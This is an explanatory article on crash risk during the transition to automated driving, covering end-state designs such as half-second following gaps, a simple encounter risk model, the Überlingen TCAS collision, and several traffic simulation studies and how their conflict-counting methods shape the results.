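# Safety risks in the transition period when AI systems are designed for their end state

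## What does it mean to design an AI system for its end state?

An end-state design is one whose safety or benefit depends on conditions that hold only in the end state, when all or nearly all participants are automated. For example, suppose a manufacturer programs a car to keep a time gap of half a second on the motorway, meaning that its front passes any point half a second after the rear of the vehicle ahead. That gap can be enough if the cars ahead and behind are also automated and all three exchange data by radio, but it is not enough if people are driving the other two.

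Suppose one car follows another at a gap of half a second. At 30 metres per second (108 kilometres an hour), that gap is 15 metres. When the car ahead brakes, the follower continues at full speed until its own brakes engage. If both cars then brake equally hard, the gap shrinks by the follower's speed multiplied by that delay, so the time gap must be at least as long as the delay, whatever the speed. If the leader sends a radio message as its brakes engage, the delay might be only 0.1 seconds, which uses up 3 of the 15 metres. A human driver's car sends no such message, so the follower has to detect the braking with its sensors. If the total delay is then 0.7 seconds, the follower needs 21 metres but has only 15.

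The car behind also matters because a car that follows another closely has to stop about as sharply as the car in front. An automated car behind it can receive the same radio message and brake at almost the same moment, but a human driver may need a second or more to react and may be following less than a second behind.

The mixed period is when automated systems and people share an environment. Farah, Olstam and Zheng (2023), in *Guest Editorial Introduction to the Special Issue*, expect vehicles with different levels of automation to share the road with ordinary road users for "quite some time" and to interact with them in new ways. Roads are a good place to study the mixed period because researchers can vary the proportion of automated vehicles in a simulation and count crashes on real streets. The problem extends beyond roads, since a software agent trained only alongside other software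 agents may also run into trouble when it starts to work with people.

### Defects, end-state designs and designs for mixed conditions

One way to tell an end-state design from a defect is to imagine moving the system, unchanged, into its end state. Brakes that fail in the rain would still fail there, so they are defective, but the half-second time gap would work. The weakness of an end-state design is therefore easy to miss in testing, because the car with the short gap passes every trial on a track where every car is automated.

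A design for mixed conditions has to stay safe at any proportion of automated vehicles, even when one automated car is alone among human drivers. It can still use short gaps where the conditions for them already hold. For example, a car could check whether both its neighbours are automated and connected, and drop back to a two-second gap when either is not. The original car is an end-state design because it keeps the same gap whichever vehicles are around it.

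Some engineers go further and use automated vehicles to compensate for the human drivers around them. Farah and colleagues summarise a method by Liu and colleagues for doing this in a line of mixed traffic. Human drivers tend to amplify a braking disturbance as it travels back along the line, but a few automated vehicles scattered among them can damp it, so the method can help before the end state is reached.

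Designing for mixed conditions can make traffic less efficient, as seen in cars now on the road. Waymo, the Alphabet company that runs driverless taxis, has released driving data that several papers in the same special issue use. Hu and colleagues compared how the Waymo car and human drivers follow other vehicles, and concluded that the Waymo car drives conservatively, which improves safety but reduces traffic efficiency. Huang and colleagues put behaviour fitted partly to Waymo data into a traffic simulation and found the benefit to traffic flow still far from ideal, possibly for the same reason. In how they follow other cars, at least, today's driverless taxis look designed for mixed conditions rather than the end state, so a robotaxi's awkward driving isn't always a sign of end-state design.

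Some end-state weaknesses are borderline safety risks because they lead to danger only indirectly. The transport newsletter Changing Lanes describes a hypothetical case in which two human drivers and two robotaxis arrive together at a four-way stop. The human drivers settle who goes first by waving or edging forward. The robotaxis sit still because their software cannot interpret a wave and yields whenever another car edges forward. This is an end-state weakness because it would disappear if all four cars were automated and connected. Its direct result is only delay, but Changing Lanes predicts that after enough of these delays an impatient driver will create a safety problem by trying to pass a robotaxi on the left.

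### What designers assume about the end state

Engineers who design for the end state assume up to three things: that the other participants are machines, that the surroundings are built for machines, and that no human has a role.

The short time gap rests on the assumption that the other participants are machines. Garg and Bouroche, in another study that Farah and colleagues summarise, relaxed this assumption by simulating mixed traffic with slow human reactions and unreliable radio links. Both changes made traffic less safe and less efficient, though safety and efficiency still improved as the proportion of connected automated vehicles rose. Longer time gaps made traffic much safer but less efficient. This is roughly the trade-off one would expect, since designers have to give up close following, a large part of what the end state offers, while people are still driving.

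How much a vehicle depends on its surroundings varies with how it gets its information. *Autonomous Vehicles & Traffic Safety* (European Commission, 2018) distinguishes a sensor-based approach, in which the vehicle observes the road itself, from a connectivity-based approach, in which it communicates with other vehicles and roadside equipment. The connectivity-based approach depends more on the end state because it needs other people to buy and install compatible radios. Sensor-based systems also need suitable roads. The same report describes driver-assistance systems that look up to 200 metres ahead for readable lane markings and do not operate on tighter curves. An extreme case of dependence on the end state would be a junction with no traffic lights, where a computer assigns each approaching vehicle a time to cross but pedestrians have no receiver for its instructions.

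A car with no steering wheel or pedals, which Waymo had already built by 2018, embodies the assumption that no human has a part to play. Nobody inside can take over. Yet people are still involved in running driverless taxis. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports from state regulatory data that Waymo's cars in California made 161,824 stops for remote assistance in the third quarter of 2026, about 4 for every 100 rides. (Remote assistance means staff at a distance who answer a driverless vehicle's questions when it is unsure.)

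These assumptions can fail separately. On a closed site where only automated trucks run, the other participants are all machines, but the trucks may still depend on staff when they get stuck. Some of the assumptions may never hold on public roads. Changing Lanes argues that emergency crews, construction workers, rural residents and hobbyists will keep driving, that pedestrians and cyclists will remain, and that the likely outcome is "permanent hybridity". If that is right, public roads will never meet the conditions of a design that requires every participant to be a machine.

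### Levels of automation and other traffic terms

SAE International, an engineering standards body, first published its levels of driving automation in 2014. In outline they are:

| Level | What the system does | What the human does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most warns or intervenes for a moment | Drives |
| 1 | Controls steering or speed | Does the rest of the driving |
| 2 | Controls steering and speed | Watches the road the whole time and corrects errors |
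| 3 | Drives under stated conditions | Resumes driving when the system asks |
| 4 | Drives under stated conditions and reaches a safe stop unaided if it cannot continue | Nothing, while those conditions hold |
| 5 | Drives anywhere a person could | Nothing |

An automated vehicle (Levels 3 to 5) drives itself, at least under stated conditions, without human supervision. At Level 3, a human must still be available for a takeover, in which the machine passes control to the human, who must resume driving. The design of a Level 3 car must therefore account for that human. The levels describe features more than whole cars. The European Commission notes that one vehicle can operate at different levels depending on which feature is on. The levels also do not imply an order in which products must reach the market.

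Connection is separate from automation. The European Commission uses "connected vehicle" for a car with a human driver and a radio link to other vehicles or to the road. A connected automated vehicle has the radio link and drives itself. An unconnected automated vehicle relies only on its own sensors, even when the car in front is also automated.

The automated share, called the penetration rate in traffic papers, is the fraction of vehicles that are automated. Writers may count different vehicles as automated. Changing Lanes puts the most dangerous moment at a share of about 50%, but includes cars with driver assistance, which a human must supervise. That claim is based on how drivers are likely to behave, while researchers have also used simulations to test how crash risk changes with the share.

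An automated car can also have human-driven neighbours even when most traffic is automated. If automated cars are scattered at random and make up 20% of traffic, the chance that the cars ahead and behind are both automated is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. At a share of 50% the chance is 25%, and at 80% it is still only 64%. The car with the half-second gap would therefore spend most of the mixed period with at least one human-driven car directly ahead or behind.

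### How long the mixed period could last

Cars last a long time, so even a sudden change in what people buy takes decades to work through the fleet. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that owners replace 5% of all cars each year and that every replacement is automated from the first day. Each year the human-driven remainder shrinks to 95% of what it was, so the automated share after *t* years is

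1 − 0.95^*t*

The automated share of the fleet reaches 40% after 10 years, 64% after 20 and 79% after 30. Going from 20% to 80% takes about 27 years, because the human-driven share has to fall from 80% to 20%, a quarter of its earlier level, and it shrinks by only 5% a year (0.95^27 ≈ 0.25).

Most of the example's assumptions favor automation. If only half of the replacements were automated, the share would reach 20% after 10 years and level off at 50%, so the mixed period would never end. Faster replacement would shorten the mixed period. At 10% a year, with every replacement automated, the share would rise from 20% to 80% in about 13 years. The European Commission cites a 2017 estimate by Litman that full automation will become common and affordable between 2040 and 2060. At the example's replacement rate of 5% a year, the slow rise through the middle shares would begin only around then.

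### The present scale of driverless service

Driverless taxis are now an ordinary commercial service in some cities. Waymo operates in 15 US cities and provided 15 million rides in 2025, according to Hong (2026) in *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion*. Changing Lanes puts its current volume at 500,000 paid trips a week. In California, Hubbard counts 1,528,823 driverless rides in September 2026, about 357,000 a week. Abroad, the Chinese company Baidu's Apollo Go service covered about 34 million automated kilometres in the third quarter of 2026, according to 杨 (2026) in *百度Q3财报*.

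Waymo still accounts for a tiny share of US driving. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2023) estimated that US drivers made 227 billion trips in 2022, or about 4.4 billion a week, so Waymo provides roughly one trip in 8,700. Its share of miles is smaller, at about one in 16,500. Waymo adds 50 million driverless miles a quarter, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026), and the Federal Highway Administration's *Our Nation's Highways 2026* (2026) gives a US total of 3.3 trillion vehicle-miles for 2024.

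The share of vehicles is even smaller. *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) reports that Waymo has 4,000 vehicles and plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027. The United States had 272.4 million registered vehicles in 2019, according to FHWA's *Mobility Trends Brief*, so about one vehicle in 68,000 is a Waymo. The replacement example above would require about 13.6 million new automated vehicles a year. These figures exclude Waymo's competitors, but even if there were ten times as many driverless trips, their share of all trips would be only about a tenth of one per cent.

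Measured by miles driven, the mixed period could be shorter than the replacement example implies, because each automated vehicle may drive more than a conventional one. A Waymo car covers around 50,000 miles a year, about four times the US average per vehicle. If a fifth of all vehicles were automated and drove four times as far as the rest, they would account for half of all miles. Part of that driving is extra traffic, though. Hubbard found that 47.9% of Waymo's miles in California in the third quarter of 2026 had no rider aboard.

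The service is also more concentrated than national averages show. A driver in San Francisco meets far more driverless cars than one in rural Nebraska, who may never have seen one. Still, none of these figures is close to the middle shares, where human drivers and driverless cars would be on the road in similar numbers. Researchers have to study crash risk at those shares mostly in simulation, because the crash records of driverless cars come from streets where nearly every other driver is human.

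## Why can a design that is best at the end be worse on the way there?

The general answer comes from an economics paper, "The General Theory of Second Best" (Lipsey and Lancaster, 1956), which deals with cases where the best outcome requires several conditions to hold at once. If one condition fails and can't be restored, meeting the others may no longer help and can even make things worse. *A Note on the Origins of The General Theory of Second Best* (Gradoz, 2025) gives the example of a cook who starts a chocolate cake and finds there is no chocolate. The cook would do better to make something else or go to a bakery than to follow the rest of the recipe.

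*Reflections on the general theory of second best at its golden jubilee* (Lipsey, 2007) restates a tariff example from the original article. A small country makes one good and imports two others. Free trade in both imports would be best, but the duty on one of them is fixed. Should the country abolish the duty on the other?

For example, suppose the country bakes its own bread and imports butter and rice, and the duty on rice is fixed. That duty already leads people to eat too much bread and too little rice. Abolishing the duty on butter would encourage them to eat still more bread, because they eat bread with butter. The best duty on butter is therefore higher than the duty on rice. If, instead of butter, the country imported something people eat with rice, the best policy would be to subsidise it. Free trade is right for this country only if it applies to both imports.

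Similarly, the half-second gap between cars works on a motorway where every car broadcasts its braking, but it is dangerous while many cars don't.

*The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think* separates the mathematics of this theorem about prices from its economic interpretation and argues that the result extends to many other fields. It works out in detail only the extension to abstract principles for judging institutions, so applying the theorem to road safety needs a separate argument.

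The theorem does not apply where the parts of a system do not affect one another. Lipsey accepts this but knows of few, if any, demonstrated cases in a real economy. Such cases are easier to find in road traffic. For example, an automated car never drives drunk, and that benefit is the same whether or not the other cars are automated.

The theorem means that we cannot assume a step towards a good end state is itself an improvement, so someone has to check each step. It does not show that partial automation is dangerous. Lipsey reaches a similar conclusion about economic policy. No model includes every way a real economy departs from the ideal, so nobody can calculate the second-best policy for the whole economy. Lipsey recommends looking for improvements in specific situations, using theory, evidence and a good deal of judgement.

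### A simple model of encounters

A simple model with invented numbers can illustrate when the transition to a safer end state includes a more dangerous period.

Suppose that crashes happen only when two vehicles meet, and that vehicles meet at random. If a fraction *p* of them is automated, an encounter involves two human drivers with probability (1 − *p*)², one human driver and one automated vehicle with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), and two automated vehicles with probability *p*². Let *h* be the risk of a crash when two human drivers meet, *m* the risk in a mixed encounter, and *a* the risk when two automated vehicles meet. Total risk is then

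R(*p*) = *h*(1 − *p*)² + 2*mp*(1 − *p*) + *ap*²

At *p* = 0 the slope of this curve is 2(*m* − *h*). As long as automated vehicles are safer with each other than people are, total risk rises at first exactly when *m* exceeds *h*. This initial slope does not depend on *a*, because the first few automated vehicles almost never meet one another and only turn encounters between two people into mixed ones.

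Let *h* = 1, so that risk starts at 1, and let *a* = 0.1. If *m* = 1.5, total risk is 1 + *p* − 1.9*p*². It peaks at about 1.13 near *p* = 0.26 and falls below its starting level only after *p* = 0.53. If *m* = 0.6, total risk is 1 − 0.8*p* − 0.1*p*², which falls as *p* rises.

People who keep driving have a different risk curve. They meet another human driver with probability 1 − *p* and an automated vehicle with probability *p*, so their own risk is *h*(1 − *p*) + *mp*.

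| Automated share | Total risk if *m* = 1.5 | A human driver's own risk if *m* = 1.5 | Total risk if *m* = 0.6 | A human driver's own risk if *m* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 20% | 1.12 | 1.10 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| 50% | 1.03 | 1.25 | 0.58 | 0.80 |
| 80% | 0.58 | 1.40 | 0.30 | 0.68 |

With *m* = 1.5, a human driver's risk keeps rising even as total risk falls. At a share of 80%, total risk is 42% lower than at the start, but each remaining driver's risk is 40% higher. A city that published only total crash figures would miss this increase. Some of these drivers may have little choice, since Changing Lanes expects emergency crews and rural residents to be among those who keep driving.

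The same model can be used to compare the end-state design (*m* = 1.5, *a* = 0.1) with a cautious design that is safer around people (*m* = 0.6) but less safe among machines (*a* = 0.3). Once everything is automated, the end-state design has a third of the cautious design's risk, but the cautious design is safer whenever the share of automated cars is below 90%. A manufacturer that tested both only among automated cars would pick the end-state design, which would be the wrong choice for most of the mixed period.

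Raising *m* makes the period of increased risk longer and its peak higher. With *m* = 3, risk peaks at about 1.8 near *p* = 0.41 and stays above its starting level until *p* = 0.82. If *a* is smaller than *h*, the peak always comes before half the vehicles are automated. Changing Lanes predicts a peak at a share of about 50%, which would require either extremely dangerous mixed encounters or some factor outside the model.

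The model leaves out quite a lot. The value of *m* may change with *p*, since drivers who meet more automated cars may get used to them or learn to take advantage of their caution. Manufacturers will also revise their software. Even *h* might change if drivers who see short gaps around them begin to follow more closely.

Vehicles also don't meet at random. Driverless taxis cluster in a few cities, which makes mixed encounters rarer than the formula implies. In the extreme case where automated and human-driven vehicles never met, total risk would be *h*(1 − *p*) + *ap*, which falls in a straight line as *p* rises, however large *m* is. Some dangers also involve more than two vehicles. For example, a car with a half-second gap needs automated vehicles both in front and behind.

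Most importantly, the model takes *m* as given. It might exceed *h* because of short gaps, for example, or because machines trained together may learn conventions that people do not share. To find out how large the risk is, researchers have to simulate how the vehicles brake and steer, or count real crashes.

### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a passenger jet and a cargo jet collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. Both aircraft carried a working Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS). One crew obeyed TCAS and the other obeyed the air traffic controller. The aircraft would probably have stayed apart if both crews had obeyed TCAS, or if both had obeyed the controller.

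TCAS sends radio queries to the transponders on nearby aircraft, which reply with their altitude. Every second, it recalculates the time left until the closest approach. At high altitude, it issues a warning when that time drops below 48 seconds and a "resolution advisory", an instruction to change height, when it drops below 35. If both aircraft carry the system, the two computers coordinate so that one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend". The pilots then have to fly the manoeuvre themselves.

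The official German inquiry, BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), reconstructs the last minute from the flight recorders. A Tupolev flying from Moscow to Barcelona and a Boeing flying from Bergamo to Brussels were both at about 36,000 feet, on crossing paths. Forty-three seconds before the collision, the controller in Zurich told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seven seconds later, as they began descending, TCAS issued a "climb" advisory to the Tupolev and a "descend" advisory to the Boeing, whose pilot descended.

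The Tupolev's copilot pointed out that the system was instructing them to climb. The pilot in command replied that the controller was guiding them down, and the controller then repeated the instruction to descend. The two aircraft descended at nearly the same rate, less than 100 feet apart in height, and collided at 34,890 feet.

Eurocontrol, the European air traffic agency, simulated the encounter and found that the first TCAS advisories would have separated the aircraft safely if both crews had followed them accurately. The controller's instruction would probably have worked too. If the Boeing had stayed level while the Tupolev flew the same descent, the Tupolev would have passed about 1,100 feet below it. In the encounter model, the risk was low if both crews followed TCAS or both followed the controller, and very high if one crew followed TCAS and the other followed the controller.

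The controller was working alone at two workstations that night, with the radar system in a reduced mode, and noticed the conflict too late to keep the aircraft the required distance apart. BFU also names the poor integration of TCAS into aviation as a cause. It judged that the system "only makes sense" if crews all over the world rely on it and comply.

The rules of the time did not ensure that. International procedures let pilots use their best judgement, and the manufacturer's guide described TCAS as a backup to air traffic control. The Tupolev's operating manual described keeping a lookout and obeying the controller as the most important means of avoiding collisions, but elsewhere it prohibited manoeuvres against a TCAS advisory. The United States had required TCAS since 1993 and Europe since 2000, but Russia did not require it on domestic flights. The Tupolev's operator needed it to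 fly to Europe, but the crew had not practised with it in a simulator because the available simulators lacked the equipment.

The danger was already known when the aircraft collided. *ACAS Bulletin 1* (Law, 2002), a Eurocontrol safety notice then in preparation, describes an earlier event in which a controller gave an instruction opposite to a TCAS advisory.

TCAS could reverse both advisories if one crew did the opposite of what it advised. The version on board could do so only if the aircraft that would now be told to climb was already more than 100 feet above the other, and these two were descending at almost the same altitude. Engineers had developed a modification to this logic before the accident. In Eurocontrol's simulation, the modified system issued a reversal that would have given enough separation if the Boeing's crew had responded to it. The modification made TCAS better suited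 to mixed conditions because it depended less on the other crew complying.

Three months after the collision, BFU recommended that pilots be required to follow TCAS whatever the controller says. FOCA, the Swiss aviation office, states in its notice *Resolution advisories* (2025) that this is now the rule, but pilots don't follow it consistently. In *What's Going On Up There?*, a study of nine million flight hours, Drozdowski and Michalski classified only 38% of advisories as followed. Compliance was much better 12 seconds after the advisory, but crews still flew almost a third of them incorrectly.

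According to IFATCA's *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, a reminder from the international associations of controllers and pilots, crews in the same study manoeuvred in the opposite direction in 34% of cases. Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) also found that aircraft flew every day in the busiest part of European airspace with TCAS out of service or set to give warnings without advisories. About twenty years after Überlingen, TCAS still did not have the universal compliance it depends on, despite a mandate and a clear rule.

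### How a bad middle stretch can stall the transition

A period of higher risk may also keep a society from ever reaching the end state. In the encounter model, an automated vehicle meets a human driver with probability 1 − *p* and another automated vehicle with probability *p*, so its owner's risk is *m*(1 − *p*) + *ap*. With *m* = 1.5, the first buyer's risk rises from 1 to 1.5. Buying an automated car is safer than continuing to drive only when *p* is above about 0.26.

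Total risk peaks at the same share, 26%, because the slope of the total risk curve is always twice the difference between an automated vehicle's risk and a human driver's. If people chose their cars on safety alone, the automated share would shrink to zero from any point below 26% and grow to 100% from any point above it.

People also buy cars for reasons other than safety. A commuter may want to sleep on the way to work, and a taxi company may want to save on wages. Adoption could then continue even while each early purchase added risk, but half of that added risk would fall on other road users, who could reasonably ask their government to intervene.

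The period of higher risk could also last a long time. In the fleet where owners replace 5% of cars each year and every replacement is automated, with *m* = 1.5 and constant traffic, total risk would peak after about 6 years and stay above its starting level for nearly 15. A regulator who stopped sales in year 6 because crashes had gone up would be reading the data correctly. The crashes avoided later would not make up for the extra ones until about year 24. Several governments in a row would have to defend a policy that had so far caused more crashes than it prevented, in order to reach an end state that nobody had yet seen.

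A transition can also stall partway. If only half of the replacements were automated, the automated share would level off at 50%. Total risk would settle about 2.5% above its starting level, and the risk to each remaining human driver would stay 25% higher indefinitely. With *m* = 0.6 these increases do not occur, because the first buyer's risk drops from 1 to 0.6 and every later purchase also makes other road users safer.

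According to the BFU, the United States required TCAS in airliners with more than 30 seats from the end of 1993, after a series of accidents and near misses. Europe began requiring it in large aircraft in 2000, allowed a transition period, and closed its airspace after September 2001 to those still without it. The European requirement was due to cover smaller aircraft from 2005.

These mandates had an advantage that a mandate for half-second gaps would lack. TCAS can track any aircraft with a working transponder, even one without TCAS, so the first airline to install it gained some protection. European authorities could also ban aircraft that did not comply. A government might ban human-driven cars from a motorway, but it could hardly keep pedestrians and cyclists off ordinary city streets.

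## What happens to crash risk as the automated share rises?

Most simulations predict fewer near-collisions on a fully automated road than on a fully human-driven one, but their results differ for the shares in between. In some, near-collisions fall steadily as automated vehicles replace human drivers. In others, they rise before they fall, or fall and then rise again. Much of the difference comes from how the researchers programmed the automated cars and which near-collisions they counted.

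### How researchers simulate mixed traffic

A researcher first builds a simulated road network, usually from an online map, and adjusts the traffic until its vehicle counts or travel times resemble those on the real roads. Each vehicle follows a driver model, a set of equations that updates its speed several times a second based on the gap to the vehicle ahead, the difference in their speeds and the driver's preferred speed. Other rules decide when it changes lanes. To simulate an automated car, the researcher changes the numbers in its equations, for example by halving its reaction time or letting it follow more closely.

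In a typical experiment, the automated share rises from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points, which gives 11 scenarios. The researcher runs each scenario several times because vehicles arrive at random, so each run differs.

Simulated drivers seldom crash, since their equations keep them apart. Researchers therefore count conflicts, near-collisions that stand in for crashes. Many use the Surrogate Safety Assessment Model, a program from the US Federal Highway Administration that searches the vehicles' recorded paths for two signs of danger. One is a short time to collision, the number of seconds until two vehicles would hit each other if neither changed speed or course. For one car following another,

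time to collision = gap ÷ (follower's speed − leader's speed)

A car 12 metres behind another and moving 10 metres per second faster has a time to collision of 1.2 seconds. That counts as a conflict because it is below the program's default threshold of 1.5 seconds. The other sign of a conflict is a short post-encroachment time, the time between one vehicle leaving a spot and another reaching it. Its default threshold is 5 seconds.

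These measures can miss the danger of following too closely. If two cars travel half a second apart at the same speed, the gap between them is not shrinking, so no time to collision can be calculated, even if the second car would have little room to stop in an emergency. The count rises only if something in the simulation makes the car in front brake. Simulated drivers also never look at a phone or drive drunk, so the simulations leave out many of the crashes that automation might prevent.

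### Simulations near Geelong and in Madrid

In an early study, *Crash Severity and Rate Evaluation of Conventional Vehicles in Mixed Fleets*, Sinha, Chand and colleagues (2020) simulated a motorway near Geelong, Australia, along with its junctions and roundabouts. They ran each of 11 scenarios three times. Their automated cars kept a gap of only 0.5 metres, a far more extreme end-state design than the half-second gap in the earlier example, which is 15 metres at 30 metres per second.

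Sinha and colleagues counted a conflict only when the following driver was human, because researchers had no accepted thresholds for automated followers. They therefore left out cases where an automated car closes in on the vehicle ahead, which is where a half-metre gap would matter most. They divided the number of potential collisions by the number of human-driven vehicles.

This rate fell until the automated share reached 60% and then rose. It dropped to zero at 100%, but only because no human drivers remained. Conflicts between two human drivers became rarer as the share rose, while conflicts in which a person followed an automated car became more common. Near-misses also tended to be closer, with shorter times to collision at a 90% share than with no automated cars. When simulated vehicles collided, however, the difference in their speeds tended to be smaller, so the impacts would have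 been milder.

Sinha and colleagues suggest that human drivers may not be able to adapt to the synchronised driving around them. The simulation cannot test this, because its human drivers followed standard driver models and could not adapt. In the encounter model, a human driver's risk changes in a straight line as the automated share rises. Near Geelong it fell and then rose, so the risk of each encounter must have changed with the share. The first automated cars may, for example, have smoothed the traffic for everybody.

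Once the automated share passes 60%, risk rises for each remaining human driver, but not necessarily for the road as a whole. Between 60% and 90%, the number of human-driven vehicles falls by three-quarters, so the total number of these conflicts would rise only if the rate per driver more than quadrupled.

*Driving Automation Systems Penetration and Traffic Safety* (Antonakaki, Oikonomou and colleagues, 2024) simulated city streets instead, using rush hour in Villaverde, a district of Madrid. It ran the simulation ten times at each of 11 automated shares and recorded 242,150 conflicts. The number of conflicts was highest at shares of 40% and 100%. It fell between 40% and 60%, then began to rise again at about 80%. As the share rose, rear-end conflicts became more common, while lane-change and crossing conflicts became rarer. Conflicts with a time to collision of zero, meaning that the simulated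 vehicles touched, were most frequent at a share of 10%.

The peak at 100% is probably due in large part to the time-to-collision threshold used to count conflicts. Antonakaki and colleagues state that they used 1.5 seconds for human-driven vehicles and 0.5 seconds for automated ones, which react faster. Yet most of the conflicts they report at a 100% share had a time to collision between 0.9 and 1.3 seconds. A threshold of 0.5 seconds would have excluded these, so they seem to have applied the 1.5-second threshold to automated vehicles too.

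The zero-second peak at 10% is also doubtful. Sekadakis, Oikonomou and colleagues, in *Predicting Conflict Severity and Safety Impacts of Automated Vehicles*, discard every conflict at or below 0.1 seconds because such values typically come from software limitations. Two of them also worked on the Madrid study. Researchers on Levitate, a European project on automated transport, discarded these conflicts for the same reason, according to SWOV's *Road safety related impacts within the Levitate project*.

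Antonakaki and colleagues attribute the extra rear-end conflicts to cautious automated cars that surprise the people behind them. But they had given those cars an aggressive profile, with a reaction time of 0.4 seconds instead of 0.8 and a smaller safety margin, and elsewhere in the paper they attribute the conflicts to short gaps. Part of the explanation could be that the automated cars could brake harder, at about 9 metres per second squared compared with about 5 for the human-driven ones. From 50 kilometres an hour, the automated car can stop in 11 metres, while the human driver behind needs 19 metres plus the distance covered before reacting.

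### Studies that found steadier improvement

Another early simulation study, *Evaluating the safety impact of connected and autonomous vehicles on motorways* (Papadoulis, Quddus and Imprialou, 2019), found fewer conflicts at every automated share tested. Conflicts fell by 12–47% at a share of 25%, 50–80% at 50%, 82–92% at 75% and 90–94% at 100%.

A Toronto team modelled traffic conflicts at 78 junctions with traffic lights and converted them into expected crashes. US DOT's *Crash-conflict models suggests a 50 percent AV market penetration rate can reduce* (2018) reports 33.94 crashes per junction per year with no automated vehicles, 25.66 at a share of 50% and 24.74 at 100%. About 90% of the reduction came in the first half of the transition. The team tested only those three shares, so it would have missed a peak in crashes at 20% or 30%.

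Miqdady, de Oña and colleagues (2023), in *Studying traffic safety during the transition period*, simulated more realistic fleets on a motorway around Granada, Spain. They tested nine mixtures of human-driven cars and cars at automation Levels 1 to 4. Conflicts fell at every step, from 3,251 with only human drivers to 192 with only Level 4 vehicles. The first step, in which 25% of vehicles had some automation, mostly at Levels 1 and 2, cut conflicts by 18.9%. With half the fleet still human-driven, the reduction was 48.5%.

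When human drivers made up 5% of traffic, they were the followers in 11% of conflicts. But total conflicts had fallen by 80%, so based on the published figures, the average human driver was the follower in fewer than half as many conflicts as at the start.

Virdi, Grzybowska and colleagues (2019) found in *A safety assessment of mixed fleets with Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* that, when 90% of vehicles were automated, there were 48% fewer conflicts at a junction with traffic lights, 98% fewer at a roundabout and no conflicts at a junction governed by priority rules. According to Miqdady and colleagues, however, the benefit at traffic lights appeared mainly at high automated shares.

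Virdi and a co-author also worked on the Geelong study, which used the same algorithm to control its automated cars. The two studies gave different curves partly because Virdi and colleagues included automated followers, with a threshold of 0.5 seconds, while the Geelong team left them out and divided by the number of human-driven vehicles.

### How the threshold changes the result in Munich

*A simulation-based impact assessment of autonomous vehicles in urban networks* (Sadid and Antoniou, 2024) shows most clearly how much the method of counting conflicts matters. It simulated the morning rush hour in central Munich at six shares of automated cars, with 12 runs each. Using a threshold of 1.5 seconds for every vehicle, it counted 16,455 conflicts with no automated cars, 22,154 at a share of 20%, 27,661 at 40%, 26,586 at 60%, 17,985 at 80% and 12,413 at 100%. Compared with no automated cars,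 conflicts were 68% higher at a share of 40% and 25% lower at 100%.

Sadid and Antoniou then lowered the threshold for automated followers to 0.75 seconds and kept 1.5 seconds for human ones. The rise disappeared. They also broke the conflicts down by who was following whom, which makes it possible to work out the number per human driver:

| Automated share | Conflicts, 1.5 s for all | Conflicts, 0.75 s for automated followers | Conflicts with a human follower | The same per human-driven vehicle (0% share = 1) |
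|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16,455 | 16,455 | 16,455 | 1.00 |
| 40% | 27,661 | 15,038 | 13,338 | 1.35 |
| 80% | 17,985 | 6,521 | 4,437 | 1.35 |
| 100% | 12,413 | 2,648 | 0 | – |

The last column does not depend on the threshold for automated cars. In this simulation, each remaining human driver had about 35% more conflicts as a follower than before automation, at both 40% and 80% automated share. With 30% less traffic, the increase was more than 50%. So even if the lower threshold is right and the road as a whole gets steadily safer, the remaining human drivers may not be any safer.

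The lower threshold of 0.75 seconds is disputed. The 1.5-second value comes from studies of human drivers, and a car that reacts in a fraction of a second can recover from situations that a person could not. Applying the human value to it would label ordinary automated driving as dangerous. But the lower value assumes that automated cars handle short gaps safely, which is part of what the simulation is meant to test. It also covers only the automated car and the vehicle in front, leaving out the driver behind, who has to brake too if the automated car brakes hard to avoid a collision.

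US DOT's summary, *Simulation Study on Automated Vehicles in Munich, Germany* (2025), gives the 25% reduction at full automation but does not mention the rise at middle shares. An official who read only that summary would think the Munich study found another case of steady improvement.

### Why the curves disagree

Differences in threshold do not fully explain why results vary. The Granada and Munich teams both used 1.5 seconds for human followers, yet conflicts per human driver fell by more than half in Granada and rose by a third in Munich. One likely reason is how the automated cars drove. Miqdady and colleagues chose a cautious style because the first automated cars would have to share the road with people.

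Sadid and Antoniou instead used settings from an earlier computer search for the best driving behaviour at each share. The automated cars had a target time gap of 0.8 seconds at shares of 20% and 40%, and 1 second from 60% upwards. The target for simulated human drivers was 1 second throughout. The automated cars therefore followed more closely than the human drivers at the shares where conflicts were rising. The shorter gap can't fully explain the rise, because conflicts were almost as high at 60%, but the Munich curve shows the effect of changing the software as well as the share.

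The studies also differed in setting, since Granada's covered a motorway outside the rush hour and Munich's covered city streets at their busiest. Miqdady and colleagues describe a study by Guériau and Dusparic of Level 2 and Level 4 vehicles on both motorways and urban roads. In that study, conflicts rose by 30% at low automated shares and fell by 50–80% at high ones, but congestion affected conflicts more than the automated share did.

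Very cautious vehicles can also increase conflicts, because other drivers keep catching up with them. Sekadakis and colleagues simulated slow automated shuttles at five European pilot sites. Conflicts per kilometre driven rose by 27% in the Greek town of Trikala and by 14–29% at a depot in Madrid, barely changed at two other sites, and fell by 5% on a Swedish campus. But conflicts were less serious on average when the shuttles were on the road. The odds that a conflict had a time to collision of 1 second or less were about 9% lower. Counting conflicts alone therefore probably overstates the danger of these shuttles.

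Fleets with the same 40% automated share can also differ greatly in how automated their vehicles are. Oikonomou and Yannis simulated 15 stages of adoption in central Athens, with separate driver models for partially and fully automated vehicles. According to NRSO, a road safety observatory at the National Technical University of Athens, fully automated vehicles reduced crash risk as their share grew, while partially automated ones (Levels 2 and 3) slightly increased it. This disagrees with the Granada result, in which a fleet with mostly Level 1 and 2 automation already had fewer traffic conflicts. Traffic density, queues and stop signs influenced risk most in the Athens simulation.

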